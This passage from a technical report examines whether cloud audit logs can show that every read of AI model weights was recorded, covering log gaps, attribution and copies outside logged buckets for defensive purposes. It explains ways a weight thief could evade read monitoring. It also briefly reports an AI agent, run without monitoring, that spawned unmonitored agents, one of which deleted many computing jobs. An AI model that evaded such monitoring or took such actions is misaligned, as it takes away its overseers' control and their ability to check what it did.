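The bucket name and key together identify the object, here the third file of a checkpoint. The last field shows that S3 sent 8,388,608 bytes (8 MiB). Investigators can't count on having this number. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* lists bytes transferred among the details that data events leave out, but adds that they "might be available" for some operations, including GetObject.

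Amazon also records failed requests, with an error code such as AccessDenied. An investigator who wants to know who obtained the weights has to exclude those records, though a series of them from one principal may be the first sign that someone is trying to gain access.

### The same read at Google and Microsoft

The table shows where the equivalent details appear in a Google DATA_READ entry and a Microsoft StorageRead entry.

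| | Amazon GetObject event | Google DATA_READ entry | Microsoft StorageRead entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | `eventTime`, when the request finished | `timestamp`, the time of the operation | `time`, when storage received the request |
| Operation | `eventName`: GetObject | `methodName`: storage.objects.get | `operationName`: GetBlob |
| Principal | `userIdentity` | `principalEmail` | `requester`, if the request used an OAuth token |
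| Network address | `sourceIPAddress` | `callerIp` | `callerIpAddress`, with the port number |
| Object | `bucketName` and `key` | `resourceName` | `objectKey` |
| Bytes sent | `bytesTransferredOut`, for some operations | No separate field | `responseBodySize` |
| Part of the object | No separate field | No separate field | `downloadRange` |

Microsoft's entry has the most detail about what the reader received. In Microsoft's example, a `downloadRange` of bytes=0-1023 means that the request retrieved the first 1,024 bytes of the blob.

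If whoever read the file used an OAuth token, which Microsoft's identity service issues to a particular user or program, Azure's log entry for the read also contains the ID of the role assignment (Azure's term for a grant of permissions) that authorised it. An investigator could therefore trace a download to the grant that allowed it, then look up that grant in the configuration log to see who made it.

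### How many records one download leaves

AWS's *CloudTrail log file entries for Amazon S3 and S3 on Outposts* defines an event as a single request from any source and warns that events don't appear in any particular order. If a program fetches a 1 TiB checkpoint in 8 MiB pieces, the log has no single record of the download, and an investigator has to reassemble the download from 131,072 records.

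On Amazon, the investigator can select the GetObject records for one session, group them by key, and add up the bytes for each file. If the total for a file is smaller than the file, the session did not obtain all of it. A total as large as the file suggests that the session obtained the whole file, but a program that fetched some pieces twice after network errors could reach the same total with other pieces missing. On Azure, the investigator can determine whether any pieces are missing by looking for gaps between the byte ranges.

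The number of records depends on the reader's software as well as the amount of data. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage release notes*, Google added parallel downloads to its Python and Node.js libraries in October 2023. In August 2024 it added parallel downloads of files over 1 GB to Cloud Storage FUSE, which lets a server use a bucket as if it were a local folder. Programs that use these features may send many requests for a file that an older tool would fetch with one.

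A thief can therefore leave fewer records than an ordinary load does. Suppose the 1 TiB checkpoint is 256 files of 4 GiB each. A thief who requests each file whole produces 256 records, about 1/500 as many as the loading program produces. An alarm that counts read records would probably not go off, so alarms should add up the bytes read if the provider records them.

In one kind of Microsoft log, a single entry can cover several requests. The log combines blob reads with labels from Purview, a Microsoft product that classifies sensitive data. Its listed columns give the number of events in each entry, the times of the first and last requests, and the total bytes sent. This log is shorter than StorageRead, but its columns do not include the byte range of each request.

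### Telling a theft from a normal load

A theft and a normal load both consist of successful requests for the same files. An investigator can compare them by principal, destination (the address the storage service sent the data to) and volume.

How well this works depends on what the thief controls. If an intruder steals the serving role's credential and uses it from a rented server elsewhere, the record shows the usual principal at an unusual address. If an employee whose role usually reads small configuration files downloads a whole checkpoint from an office computer, the principal and the volume are unusual, though the address may look normal.

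An intruder who has taken over a serving machine is much harder to spot. The requests come from the usual role and address, and the only difference is one extra download of the weights. AWS publishes a query that totals the gigabytes each identity downloaded from each bucket, but if a thousand servers load the checkpoint in a day under one role, an extra load increases that role's total by only 0.1%.

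The developer would have a better chance if it totalled the bytes sent to each server address and compared the totals with its scheduler's list of server starts. A server that started once but fetched the checkpoint twice would then stand out. This doesn't work when servers share a NAT address, and a server might also load the checkpoint twice because it crashed. Microsoft's published query is less useful here because it totals reads and bytes for each container without separating the readers.

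### Looking at an object's details

A program can request an object's metadata, such as its size and creation time, without fetching the contents. Someone who does this for a weights file learns that the file exists and how large it is, but does not obtain any weights. Google Cloud still logs the request as DATA_READ, the same type it uses for fetching or listing objects. An investigator can set listings aside by their event name, but not metadata requests.

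Veronica Marinov, an investigator at the security company Mitiga, reported in *Security Advisory* (2023) that Google's logs recorded reading a file, downloading it, copying it to an external server and viewing its metadata as the same "Object Get" event. Marinov argued that organisations could not tell from these events whether an intruder had stolen data, because ordinary work can produce thousands or millions of them.

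Google told Mitiga that it did not consider this a vulnerability, but accepted that its logging could be better for investigations of this kind. Help Net Security's *Google Cloud Platform allows data exfiltration without a (forensic) trace* includes a longer statement from March 1, 2023, in which a Google spokesperson said that there was "no exfiltration risk" and that customers had not raised the issue, but that Google was examining the gap.

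Both sides overstated their case. Google's entries recorded the identity, address and time of each request, and Marinov advised searching them for unusual values, so victims had some evidence to work with. But the entries did not show whether a stranger had obtained a file or only looked at its size, and Google did not address this gap when it said there was no risk.

Google has since documented a way to identify one of these operations, copying between buckets, but it still logs both data and metadata requests under DATA_READ. Customers can enforce Detailed audit logging mode, which adds information about the request and the response to each entry. This might be enough to tell a download from a metadata request, but Google does not say so in its guide to storage audit logs.

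Marinov credited AWS with giving each kind of access its own event name. AWS has a separate operation for fetching metadata, HeadObject, which it suggests excluding from the log to save money. But in Marinov's AWS samples, viewing metadata appears as a GetObject event, as do downloads and reads, so the event name may depend on which tool the person used. Azure also has a separate operation for fetching metadata, GetBlobProperties.

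Because DATA_READ is broad, Google's log contains more than reads of the weights, though this does not make the log incomplete. A developer that finds one entry from an unknown principal may be unable to tell whether that principal received a few hundred bytes of metadata or a 4 GiB file, and would then have to assume it received the file.

### Copying and replication

A person can also copy weights from one bucket to another without downloading them. The storage service moves the data itself, so the address of the person's computer in the log does not show where the weights went.

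Google's read and write entries for a copy can be in different projects, because each project contains only the logs for its own resources. In the attack Marinov described, an intruder takes over an account at the victim's company and uses it to copy files into a bucket in the intruder's organisation. The victim's project would have the read entry, and the intruder's project would have the write entry if anyone had turned on write logging.

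The developer therefore has to rely on the read entry to learn where a copied object went. Google's documentation now describes a `destination` field in the entry for the read half of a rewrite, the operation that copies an object between buckets. The field contains the name of the bucket that received the data. An unfamiliar bucket name there is strong evidence of theft and a far better lead than a network address.

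Amazon records a copy as a CopyObject event. An investigator who searches only for GetObject would miss it.

Replication is a standing rule that copies new objects to a second bucket. An engineer sets up the rule with one configuration change, and the storage service then copies each new checkpoint without anyone requesting it. AWS has a separate event for this, InitiateReplication. Google has offered replication between buckets since September 2024, but its list of audited storage operations does not mention it by name.

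Replication puts a copy of the weights in a second bucket, possibly under another team's control, without any person fetching them. Whether this counts as a read depends on the purpose of the claim, so a developer that claims to have recorded every read should say whether that includes copies made by replication. To find the person responsible for such a copy, an investigator has to look in the configuration log for whoever created the replication rule, which may be months older than the checkpoint.

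### Signed links

A signed link is a web address that includes a signature and an expiry time. Until the link expires, anyone who has it can fetch the object without logging in. Developers use signed links to give a file to a partner or program that has no account with them. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage threat model report* describes such a link as a temporary bearer token, meaning that anyone who holds it can use it, and lists leaked links among the threats to stored data.

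When someone reads a file through a signed link, they can be a different person from the principal in the read record. Suppose an engineer signs a link to a weights file and emails it to a colleague, who forwards it to someone outside the company. When that person downloads the file, Amazon's record contains the engineer's identity. AWS warns that anyone who holds a valid link can access objects as if they were the original signer.

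An investigator can recognise a request made with a signed link in Amazon's records, where `AuthenticationMethod` is QueryString instead of the usual AuthHeader and the request parameters include X-Amz-Expires, the link's lifetime in seconds. These fields do not prove that anyone shared a link, because Amazon's web console also uses signed links for the person logged in to it. AWS's *Appendix A* gives these console links a default lifetime of five minutes, so an X-Amz-Expires value of 300 may indicate an ordinary download from the console. The source address is then the best evidence of who used the link, subject to the usual limits of source addresses.

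The equivalent on Azure is a shared access signature, or SAS. If an engineer signed the SAS with the storage account's key, the log entry for a request that uses it contains a hash of the key and a hash of the signature. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that cannot be used to recover the original. If the developer kept a list of the links it issued and who received each one, it could hash the signatures and look for a match. Without that list, the hashes show only that two requests used the same link.

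A program can also use the account key directly. The log entry then shows which of the account's two keys the program used, but not which holder of that key made the request. OAuth tokens are much better for attribution, because the entry contains the ID of the user or program that holds the token.

### Finding the person behind a role

Many people may use the same role. If a testing team of twelve shares the ModelTesting role, the role's name in a read record narrows the search to those twelve people and any programs they run.

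The session name can narrow the possible readers to one person. Wilson's *Tracking Federated User Access to Amazon S3* describes a company whose login system puts each employee's email address in the session name. In the log line for a download of secretformula.pdf, the requester ends in "assumed-role/ADFS-Dev/bob@example.com", so an auditor can see from that line alone that Bob downloaded the file using the ADFS-Dev role. The line comes from S3's server access logs, but CloudTrail uses the same format for roles.

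This works because the company's login system fills in the session name. Amazon does not require the name to be an email address, and Wilson notes that any unique string of the right length would do. In the record at the start of this section, the session name is loader-17, which identifies a job rather than a person. The developer would need its own record of who started that job.

Readers from other organisations can be harder to identify. In *Discrepancy between CloudTrail and S3 access logs for GetObject events*, a question on AWS's support forum, a customer compared two logs of downloads by a user from another company's account. The server access log contained the user's full identity, but the customer found that CloudTrail's entry did not match it. A developer that lets a partner read its weights may therefore have to ask the partner which employee read them.

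Microsoft notes that the ID in an Azure log entry may belong to a person or to an identity that a program or machine uses. Programs also increasingly act for people. Since April 2026, Google has offered a server through which AI agents can read and write stored objects, so a read record may reflect a decision that no employee made directly.

Even a personal identity shows only whose credential the reader used. If an intruder logs in as an employee, the intruder's reads appear under the employee's name. In the Fireworks AI breach, read records would have named the owners of the misused credentials.

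### Google's missing names and added labels

When a logged-in user downloads an object through a web browser but outside Google's console, Google redacts the user's identity (`principalEmail`) and IP address (`callerIp`) from the log entry. The entry still shows that someone downloaded the object and when. Google introduced this redaction in October 2024, when it made Data Access logs compatible with all logged-in browser downloads.

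These entries meet the fourth premise of the completeness claim but not the fifth, so a developer could truthfully say it recorded every read and still be unable to name the reader. Google suggests that customers who need more information in such cases use Cloud Storage usage logs, which are a separate kind of log. An AI developer has little reason to let anyone download weights through a browser, so it could also treat any redacted entry for a weights file as an incident to investigate.

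Google also lets customers add information to a record. A program can attach up to four labels to a request, each with a value of up to 1,200 characters, and Google copies them into the log entry. Google released this feature for general use in July 2023. In the running example, the loading program could send these two headers with each request:

```
x-goog-custom-audit-job: checkpoint-test-17
x-goog-custom-audit-justification: scheduled test of run 12
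```

An investigator who finds the read could look up the job in the scheduler and see who started it. This partly solves the problem of shared roles, because people who use the same role can still leave different labels.

The labels are only as reliable as the program that sends them. Google's instructions do not describe any check that a job exists or that a justification is true, so a thief could omit the labels or copy them from a real job. The labels are most useful when every legitimate program sends them, because the developer can then treat a read without a label as suspicious and compare the labeled reads with its list of jobs.

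Labels can also make signed links easier to trace. An engineer can include a label when creating a Google link. The signature covers the label, so the recipient cannot change it without breaking the link. If each recipient gets a separate link labeled with their name, the log will show whose link was used. AWS describes a similar method for its own signed links, using a custom parameter. If someone passes their link on, the log will still show the original recipient's name, but the developer will know whom to ask.

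## Why an enabled read log can still miss reads

Even with read logging on, a developer may have no record of some successful reads of its weights. The third premise of the completeness claim is that no filter left out any reads. This depends on settings that the developer may have narrowed to save money. The fourth premise is that every request produced a record that reached the log and stayed there. This depends partly on the provider, and both Amazon and Microsoft warn that entries can go missing.

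### Selectors that leave out reads

AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* explains that an Amazon trail delivers only the events that match its settings. In one example, a trail covers a single folder of images and logs only writes. It logs when a user deletes an image but not when a user fetches one, because fetching is a read. A developer with a trail like this could truthfully say that it logs data events for the bucket, even though it records no reads. Another example limits a trail to a single operation, DeleteObject, in one bucket.

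Under AWS's definition of a write, a trail that logs only reads would leave out copies of the weights from one bucket to another, even though S3 has to read the original to make the copy. AWS classes any operation that modifies a resource, or might modify one, as a write, and copying an object creates a new object. A developer that wants to make the completeness claim should log both reads and writes.

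Customers can also filter by identity, an option AWS announced in *Amazon CloudTrail adds new advanced event selectors for data event logging* (April 2025). AWS's *Filtering data events by using advanced event selectors* gives an example that logs every data event in a bucket except those from a role called bucket-scanner-role. This can save a lot of money, because a scanner may open every file in the bucket. But without records of the role's reads, nobody can check whether the scanner was the only program using the role.

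One of Amazon's ready-made logging templates records only events from Amazon's web console, so it would miss reads by every server that loads the weights.

Engineers can also remove a selector by accident. An Amazon trail can use either the older basic selectors or the newer advanced ones, but not both. Applying advanced selectors to a trail overwrites any basic ones. If the old selectors covered the weights and the new ones don't, the trail keeps running but stops recording reads of the weights.

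Which reads a trail records also depends on who owns the bucket. If a developer keeps weights in a bucket that belongs to a partner's account, the developer's trail records only requests from the developer's own account. The developer would need the partner's log to see everyone's reads.

### A trail with one unlogged bucket

Suppose a developer takes the cheaper approach described earlier and logs every bucket except the one that holds its training data. An engineer writes these selectors for the trail. The configuration is invented but uses Amazon's real syntax.

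```
[
  {
    "Name": "Log all objects except training data",
    "FieldSelectors": [
      { "Field": "eventCategory", "Equals": ["Data"] },
      { "Field": "resources.type", "Equals": ["AWS::S3::Object"] },
      { "Field": "resources.ARN",
        "NotStartsWith": ["arn:aws:s3:::example-training"] }
    ]
  }
]
```

Two months later, another engineer creates a bucket called example-training-snapshots and points the training program's checkpoints at it. The account now has four buckets.

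| Bucket | Contents | Does the trail log reads? |
|---|---|---|
| example-checkpoints | Checkpoints from earlier runs | Yes |
| example-release | Finished weights | Yes |
| example-training | Training data | No, as intended |
| example-training-snapshots | Checkpoints from the current run | No, by accident |

The last selector excludes every object whose full name starts with `arn:aws:s3:::example-training`. The first engineer meant to exclude only one bucket, but the new bucket's name starts with the same characters, so the trail leaves out its reads too. A slash at the end of the text would have prevented this by marking where the bucket's name ends.

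AWS's advice about the slash is inconsistent. AWS includes the slash in its examples and tells customers not to leave it out, but its table of selector fields instructs customers who want to log a whole bucket to enter only the bucket's identifier, which has no slash. Leaving out the slash is harmless in a rule that includes buckets, since the worst result is a few extra records, but in a rule that excludes buckets it can keep reads of a bucket of weights out of the log.

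If an auditor asked whether read logging was enabled, this developer could truthfully say yes. The console would show a trail that collects S3 data events, and the log would contain millions of read records. To find the gap, the auditor would have to compare the trail's selectors with a complete list of buckets, or ask the developer to fetch a test file from each bucket and then check that the log recorded each read.

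### Exempted accounts and discarded entries on Google

Google Cloud lets administrators exempt principals from selected types of Data Access logs, and it then creates no entries of those types for them. Google suggests exempting internal testing accounts from its monitoring service's logs, and one of its sample configurations exempts a service account (an identity for programs) from one type of log for a database service.

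If a developer exempted the account that its servers use to load weights from DATA_READ logging, it would lose most of its read records, but the "Data Read" box would still be ticked. Google's console shows the number of exempted principals next to each service, so a reviewer who knew to look there would notice the exemption.

The reviewer would have to check the settings of the organisation, the folder and the project, because Google combines them. Even where the organisation turned the logging on, a project's administrator can exempt more principals, but cannot remove the organisation's exemptions. The security checklist in Steampipe's *2.1 Ensure that Cloud Audit Logging is configured properly* recommends exempting no users at any level, which avoids these complications.

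A customer may also discard a log entry after Google creates it. Rules called log sinks determine where each entry goes, according to Google Cloud's *Route log entries*, and every project starts with two of them. The "_Required" sink stores Admin Activity entries, and customers cannot modify or delete it. The "_Default" sink stores nearly everything else, including read records, and customers can add exclusion filters to it or disable it. An administrator can also have every new project in the organisation start with the "_Default" sink disabled.

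Google Cloud suggests excluding Data Access logs from storage when they cause a project to exceed its free allowance. A developer that did this in the project that holds its weights would have no read records even though read logging was on. Administrators turn on DATA_READ on a separate page from the sinks, where exclusions are set, so a screenshot of that page is poor evidence that any records exist.

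A company may route every project's log entries to one central project in a way that stops them from reaching the original project's "_Default" sink. A reviewer who finds no read records in the project that holds the weights should therefore ask whether the logs are stored centrally before concluding that none exist.

On Azure, which has no such filters, the likeliest gap is a whole storage account without a diagnostic setting.

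### Entries that arrive late or never

Even if a developer's settings cover every read, an entry may not reach the log. AWS services deliver events to CloudTrail "on a best effort basis", according to AWS's *Amazon Simple Storage Service events* (2026). In its documentation for EventBridge, a service that passes events between programs, AWS explains that best-effort delivery means the sending service tries to send every event but may fail "in some rare cases". Neither document gives a failure rate.

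The alternative to best-effort delivery is durable delivery, in which the service delivers each event at least once. S3 sends durable events to EventBridge when someone creates or deletes an object, but its list of durable events includes none for reads. A developer can therefore get a durable notice that a new checkpoint exists, but only a best-effort record that someone fetched it.

AWS says CloudTrail delivers log entries an average of about five minutes after a request, but doesn't guarantee it. Tracebit, a security company, measured the delay and found this figure accurate. Occasionally entries take much longer. On August 16, 2022, Amazon warned customers in its US-EAST-1 Region that events could be up to four hours late, according to the notice reproduced in IsDown's *CloudTrail event delivery delays* (2022). Amazon expected to clear the backlog that afternoon, so the events were delayed,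 not lost. But a company that searched its log an hour after discovering a break-in could have missed recent reads and given its customers an incomplete account.

Log entries may also be lost if they can't be delivered to storage. If a trail's log bucket becomes unreachable, for example because an engineer has changed its permissions, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the files for 30 days. A developer that fixes the problem within that time should get its records. A misconfigured Google sink, by contrast, routes only the entries that arrive after someone fixes it. Google does log an error and email the customer's listed contacts, and another sink may have stored the entries that this one missed.

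Microsoft also cautions in *Resource logs* that these logs, which include StorageRead, "aren't completely lossless". It attributes this to a design meant to move petabytes of log data a day affordably, with some built-in redundancy.

### Server access logs

Amazon's cheaper option, server access logs, has the weakest guarantee. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* says these logs are not "a complete accounting of all requests". Most records arrive within a few hours, but some may arrive much later, twice or never. AWS adds that records are rarely lost, and that usage reports may include requests missing from the log.

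Changes to logging settings also take time to apply. For about an hour after a customer turns on server access logging for a bucket, S3 may log some requests and not others. If a developer creates a bucket, turns on this log and immediately saves a checkpoint there, the log could miss the first reads of that checkpoint.

Since June 2026, customers have been able to send S3 server access logs to CloudWatch as well as to a bucket (AWS, *Amazon S3 server access logs now deliver to Amazon CloudWatch Logs*, 2026). The logs are easier to search in CloudWatch, but AWS still says delivery takes a few hours and describes it as best-effort.

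The best public measurement comes from Yelp, which collects terabytes of these logs a day. Its *S3 server access logs at scale* (2025) reports that less than 0.001% of them arrived more than a couple of days late, though some took nine days. Yelp could not count records that never arrived, and it does not estimate how many there were.

Yelp's own processing creates another gap. Each day, a program converts the previous day's logs into a compact format that engineers can search. Yelp decided to leave out logs that arrive after the conversion, although it can add them later. A late record can therefore exist in a bucket but be missing from the table an investigator would search.

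### What a small loss rate would mean

Rare losses do much more damage to the completeness claim than to an investigator's chance of noticing a theft. Suppose that one entry in 100,000 never arrived, which is the rate Yelp gives as an upper limit for very late logs, and that each loss was independent of the others. On average, the log would lack 1.3 of the 131,072 entries from one full read of the 1 TiB checkpoint:

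131,072 × 0.00001 ≈ 1.3

The chance that it lacked at least one would be about 73%. About 39,000 entries would be missing over the month in the earlier cost example.

But the chance of losing all 131,072 entries for one download would be effectively zero, so the download would still be obvious in the log. Yelp relies on similar reasoning when it uses these logs to find and delete unused files. It deletes by folder and treats a folder with no records as inactive.

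This argument assumes that log entries go missing independently of one another, but an outage or a log bucket that nobody can write to may remove every entry for a stretch of time. A developer could defend the narrower claim that every full download left some record if it could also show that entries kept arriving throughout the period.

### Reads that the provider does not log

Google's audit logs do not track access to public objects, whatever the customer's settings. If a bucket is open to everyone, or to anyone with a Google account, reads of it generate no entries. Google Cloud says this helps protect end users' identities.

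A developer has no reason to make private weights public, so this limit should matter only after a mistake. If an engineer opened the wrong bucket to the public for a weekend, the Admin Activity log would show the permission change, but the audit logs could not show whether anyone downloaded the weights. The developer would have to assume that someone had. Google suggests its separate usage logs for customers who need records of public access. By contrast, Amazon's CloudTrail includes requests from anonymous users if the trail covers the bucket.

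AWS CloudTrail could not log object reads in S3 Express One Zone, the storage class that uses directory buckets, until July 9, 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events* (2024). Before then, it recorded only operations on the buckets themselves, such as creating or deleting one. If a developer kept checkpoints in a directory bucket in early 2024, no trail setting could have recorded who read them. A claim that the read logs are complete for that period has to exclude those buckets or rely on other evidence.

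### Omissions that affect only failed requests

All the gaps described so far can leave a successful read out of the log. The providers also document some omissions that affect only failed requests. These do not undermine the completeness claim, because nobody received any weights.

AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* lists three cases in which CloudTrail delivers no log entry for a request. This happens when the request's credentials are invalid, when S3 answers with a redirect to another address, or when the request comes through a VPC endpoint (a private connection between a customer's network and S3) whose own policy refuses it. If a program follows a redirect and then gets the file, CloudTrail can log that second, separate request as usual.

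Server access logs do include requests with invalid credentials, so a developer that wants to see failed attempts might keep both logs. Google logs refused reads, but the entry may lack the email address of the person who tried.

### Five-minute summaries in place of records

In November 2025, AWS introduced five-minute summaries of data events alongside the detailed records (AWS, 2025). The summaries are far smaller, so a developer with billions of records might be tempted to keep only them after a few months.

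AWS's *Aggregating data events* offers three templates, which group events by operation, by resource or by user. If the running example's download took place within one five-minute window, the summary by resource would look roughly like this, with some fields left out:

```
{
  "timeWindow": {
    "windowStart": "2026-09-15T14:00:00Z",
    "windowEnd": "2026-09-15T14:05:00Z"
  },
  "summary": {
    "primaryDimension": {
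      "dimension": "resourceARN",
      "statistics": [
        { "name": "arn:aws:s3:::example-checkpoints", "value": 131072 }
      ]
    },
    "details": [
      {
        "dimension": "eventName",
        "statistics": [ { "name": "GetObject", "value": 131072 } ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

An investigator could learn from this that someone made 131,072 requests for objects in the bucket. The names of the objects are gone, so the requests might have been for one checkpoint in pieces or for thousands of small text files. The exact time of each request and the number of bytes are also gone.

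The template that groups events by user would show which identities were active in the same five minutes. If only one role was active, the investigator could combine the two summaries and reasonably guess that this role made the reads. If two roles were reading from several buckets, the totals might not show which role read from which bucket.

The summaries may also omit some users. AWS describes them as showing "top users and actions", and a single unusual reader might not be among the top users. In AWS's sample, however, the counts for three buckets add up to the total of 1,000, so that summary leaves nothing out. A developer that kept only summaries could not meet the fifth premise, which requires each record to identify the reader and the object.

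### Deleted records and signed digests

Amazon keeps CloudTrail log files indefinitely by default, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs*, but customers can add a rule that deletes them after a set time. If that rule deletes files after 90 days, a developer making a claim about the past year has records for only the last three months. Google keeps read records for only 30 days by default. It recommends that customers who gather their logs in one project consider placing a lien on the project to prevent accidental deletion.

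A developer that still has its log files may need to show that nobody has edited them. CloudTrail can produce signed digest files for this purpose. Each hour, it writes a digest that lists the log files it delivered that hour, with a hash of each one, and signs the digest with a private key that Amazon holds. Each digest also includes the signature of the previous one.

To check the log, an auditor uses Amazon's public key to verify the signature on each digest, then computes the hash of each log file and compares it with the hash in the digest. The hashes will differ if someone has changed even one character of a log file, and the digest will still list any file that someone has deleted. Server access logs have no equivalent to this strong protection against tampering.

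A valid digest proves that the log files have not changed since CloudTrail delivered them. It does not show that CloudTrail logged every read, because CloudTrail computes the hashes from the log files and does not compare those files with the requests that S3 served. In the hypothetical configuration above, every log file would pass the check even though none would contain reads from example-training-snapshots.

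## Copies of the weights outside the logged bucket

The sixth premise of the completeness claim is that no one read the weights from an unlogged copy. The bucket's log can't confirm this because it records only requests to the storage service. Once a server has fetched a checkpoint, any program on it with permission to open the files can read them from the disk repeatedly without adding an entry to the log.

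*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes the servers that run a model for its users as a particular concern, because they hold the weights. An intruder who has taken over one of these servers can copy the files from its disk instead of downloading the checkpoint again. Comparing the bytes sent to each server with the scheduler's list of server starts might expose a second download, but it would not reveal this copying.

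During training, the memory of the training servers also holds the newest weights for several minutes before the program saves them in a checkpoint. Someone who controls those servers could copy the weights without accessing object storage.

### Where the copies are

The table lists the usual places, the log that would cover a read in each, and whether that log is on by default.

| Location of the copy | Log that would cover a read | On by default? |
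|---|---|---|
| A server's disk, including caches | The operating system's audit log | No |
| A server's memory | Usually none | No |
| A shared file system fed from a bucket | The file system's own access log, if it has one | Depends on the product |
| A disk snapshot at Amazon | CloudTrail data events, for block reads | No |
| A new disk made from a snapshot | Configuration log for making the disk; the server's audit log for reading it | Only the configuration log |
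| A container image in Amazon's registry | Configuration log | Yes |
| A container image in Google's or Microsoft's registry | Data Access logs or resource logs | No |
| A backup | Configuration log for the restore; read logging at the destination after that | Only the configuration log |
| A bucket in another account, region or cloud | Read logging for that bucket | No |

Caches are easy to overlook because software creates them without anyone deciding to copy the weights. Google's Cloud Storage FUSE, for example, can keep fetched files on the server's own disk and answer later reads from there. Google logs the first read if read logging is on, but later reads from the cache do not fetch the contents from the bucket again.

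A shared file system does the same for a whole group of servers. Amazon's FSx for Lustre can fetch a file from a linked bucket when a server first opens it, then serve the file to every other server from its own disks. A server that has mounted the file system opens files with ordinary operating-system commands, whereas CloudTrail records requests to Amazon's APIs. AWS includes "Amazon FSx API activity on volumes" in its list of data events, but that entry does not appear to cover these reads.

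Disk snapshots are a more serious gap, because engineers and backup tools make them routinely. A snapshot is a copy of everything on a virtual disk at one moment, so a snapshot of a serving machine's disk includes any weights stored there. In July 2021, AWS introduced logging for reads of individual blocks (fixed-size pieces) of a snapshot (AWS, 2021). Until then, CloudTrail recorded when someone created a snapshot, copied it or shared it with another account, but not when someone read its blocks.

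These block reads are data events, so they are not logged by default, and a trail that logs only S3 objects will not record them. AWS lists four snapshot operations that customers can log as data events, of which only GetSnapshotBlock returns the data. To log them, the developer has to add the resource type AWS::EC2::Snapshot to the trail using the newer advanced selectors. Basic selectors don't support this resource type, even though they can log every read from a bucket.

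Logging snapshot reads costs little. Amazon returns snapshot data in blocks of 512 KiB, so reading a 1 TiB checkpoint takes 2,097,152 requests, which cost about $2.10 to log. Logging a read of the same checkpoint from a bucket in 8 MiB pieces costs one-sixteenth as much, but engineers should have little reason to read whole snapshots in blocks.

Someone can also turn a snapshot into a new disk, attach it to a server and read the weights there. The configuration log will show that the disk was made, but the event an investigator needs to look for depends on how it was made. According to AWS, a disk someone creates by hand appears as a CreateVolume event, while a disk created along with a new server appears only under RunInstances, the event for launching the server. Neither event shows which files the person then opened.

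Some engineers put the weights inside a container image, a package of software and everything it needs to run, so that the model and its code are distributed together. Amazon treats a request to download an image from its registry as a management event, so the event history records it by default. A read of the same files from a bucket is not recorded by default.

For a bucket in another account or cloud, the developer needs to turn on read logging there as well, but it may not always be able to. Amazon sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon keeps a dedicated deployment account for each of those companies, which the company cannot access. A developer whose model runs in such an account would have to ask Amazon what the account logs, because it can't check the account's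 settings itself.

A developer can shorten the list by limiting where copies can exist. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described cloud policies that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Such policies reduce the risk of copies in forgotten buckets, but servers still need copies to run the model.

### One model on three clouds

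Anthropic's report lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available directly from Anthropic and through services at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It also lists versions of Claude for national security work in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, which are separate from Amazon's public cloud. The report does not cover where the weights are stored, but offering Claude through all these services probably requires copies in several places.

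A hypothetical developer with a simpler arrangement trains a model on Amazon's cloud, saves the finished 1 TiB checkpoint in its primary bucket there, then copies it to a bucket at Google and a storage account at Microsoft. On each cloud, a shared file system fetches the weights once from that cloud's storage. A thousand servers across the three clouds then copy the weights from these file systems to their own disks.

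The primary bucket receives three full reads, one for Amazon's file system and two for the copies to the other clouds. Made in 8 MiB pieces, these reads produce 393,216 log records. If the developer has all of these records, it can truthfully say that it logged every read from the primary bucket.

The weights then move another 1,002 times, twice from the other clouds' storage to their file systems and 1,000 times from a file system to a server. None of these transfers appears in the primary bucket's log. The developer would have to join the logs below before it could claim to have logged every read of the weights.

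| Log | Number | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | 3 | Reads from each cloud's object storage, plus snapshot reads at Amazon |
| Configuration logs | 3 | New snapshots, disks and buckets that could hold further copies |
| File-system access logs | 3 | Reads by the servers |
| Server audit logs | 1,000 | Reads from each server's disk |
| Records of access by the provider's staff | 3 | Reads that bypass the customer's own accounts |
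| **Total** | **1,012** | |

Only the three configuration logs are on by default. The total is also correct only if the developer never replaces a server. If the developer replaced every server daily, there would be 30,000 server audit logs a month, and the developer would need to send each one to central storage before the server shut down and its disk was lost.

Matching the entries would also take work, because the same engineer might appear as a role session at Amazon, an email address at Google and an ID number at Microsoft. On a server, the engineer might appear only as "root", the administrator account that many people and programs can use. A server's audit log may also record that a program opened a file but not how much of the file it read or where it sent the contents.

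Even a company that takes monitoring seriously can fail to log some activity on its own machines. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's second risk report, describes an incident on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task there. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believed that this agent had meant to delete only its own jobs, but it had no monitoring record to confirm this. The missing record was of the agents' activity rather than of file reads, but a log of file reads has the same weakness if it leaves out some of a cluster's users.

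A claim that every read of the weights is logged cannot be literally true, because a model's graphics processors read weights from their own memory for every token they produce, and nobody records those reads. A sensible version would cover every transfer of the weights from one system to another and every time a person or an unexpected program opened the files.

The developer in the example could get closer to this by having each server load the weights directly from object storage. The read logs would then include all thousand loads, which they miss when the servers load from intermediate file systems. If the loading program also streamed the weights straight into memory, the server's disk would hold no weight file for an intruder to copy. The intruder would have to extract the weights from memory, which is harder but would still not appear in the bucket's log.

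Limits on outgoing traffic help protect some of the copies that the bucket's logs don't cover. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3, a set of stricter safeguards for its more capable models, says the company had begun restricting how fast data could leave the environments that hold weights. Because the weights are so large, Anthropic hoped eventually to make the limits low enough that a thief would have great difficulty getting them out before it noticed. Such limits provide evidence about whether the weights left, which matters more to most people than who read them, but they don't show that every read was recorded.

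### Access by the provider's own staff

A cloud provider owns the disks and servers that hold its customers' weights. If one of its employees read the data directly from that equipment, the employee would send no request to the customer's bucket, so the customer's read log would not record the read.

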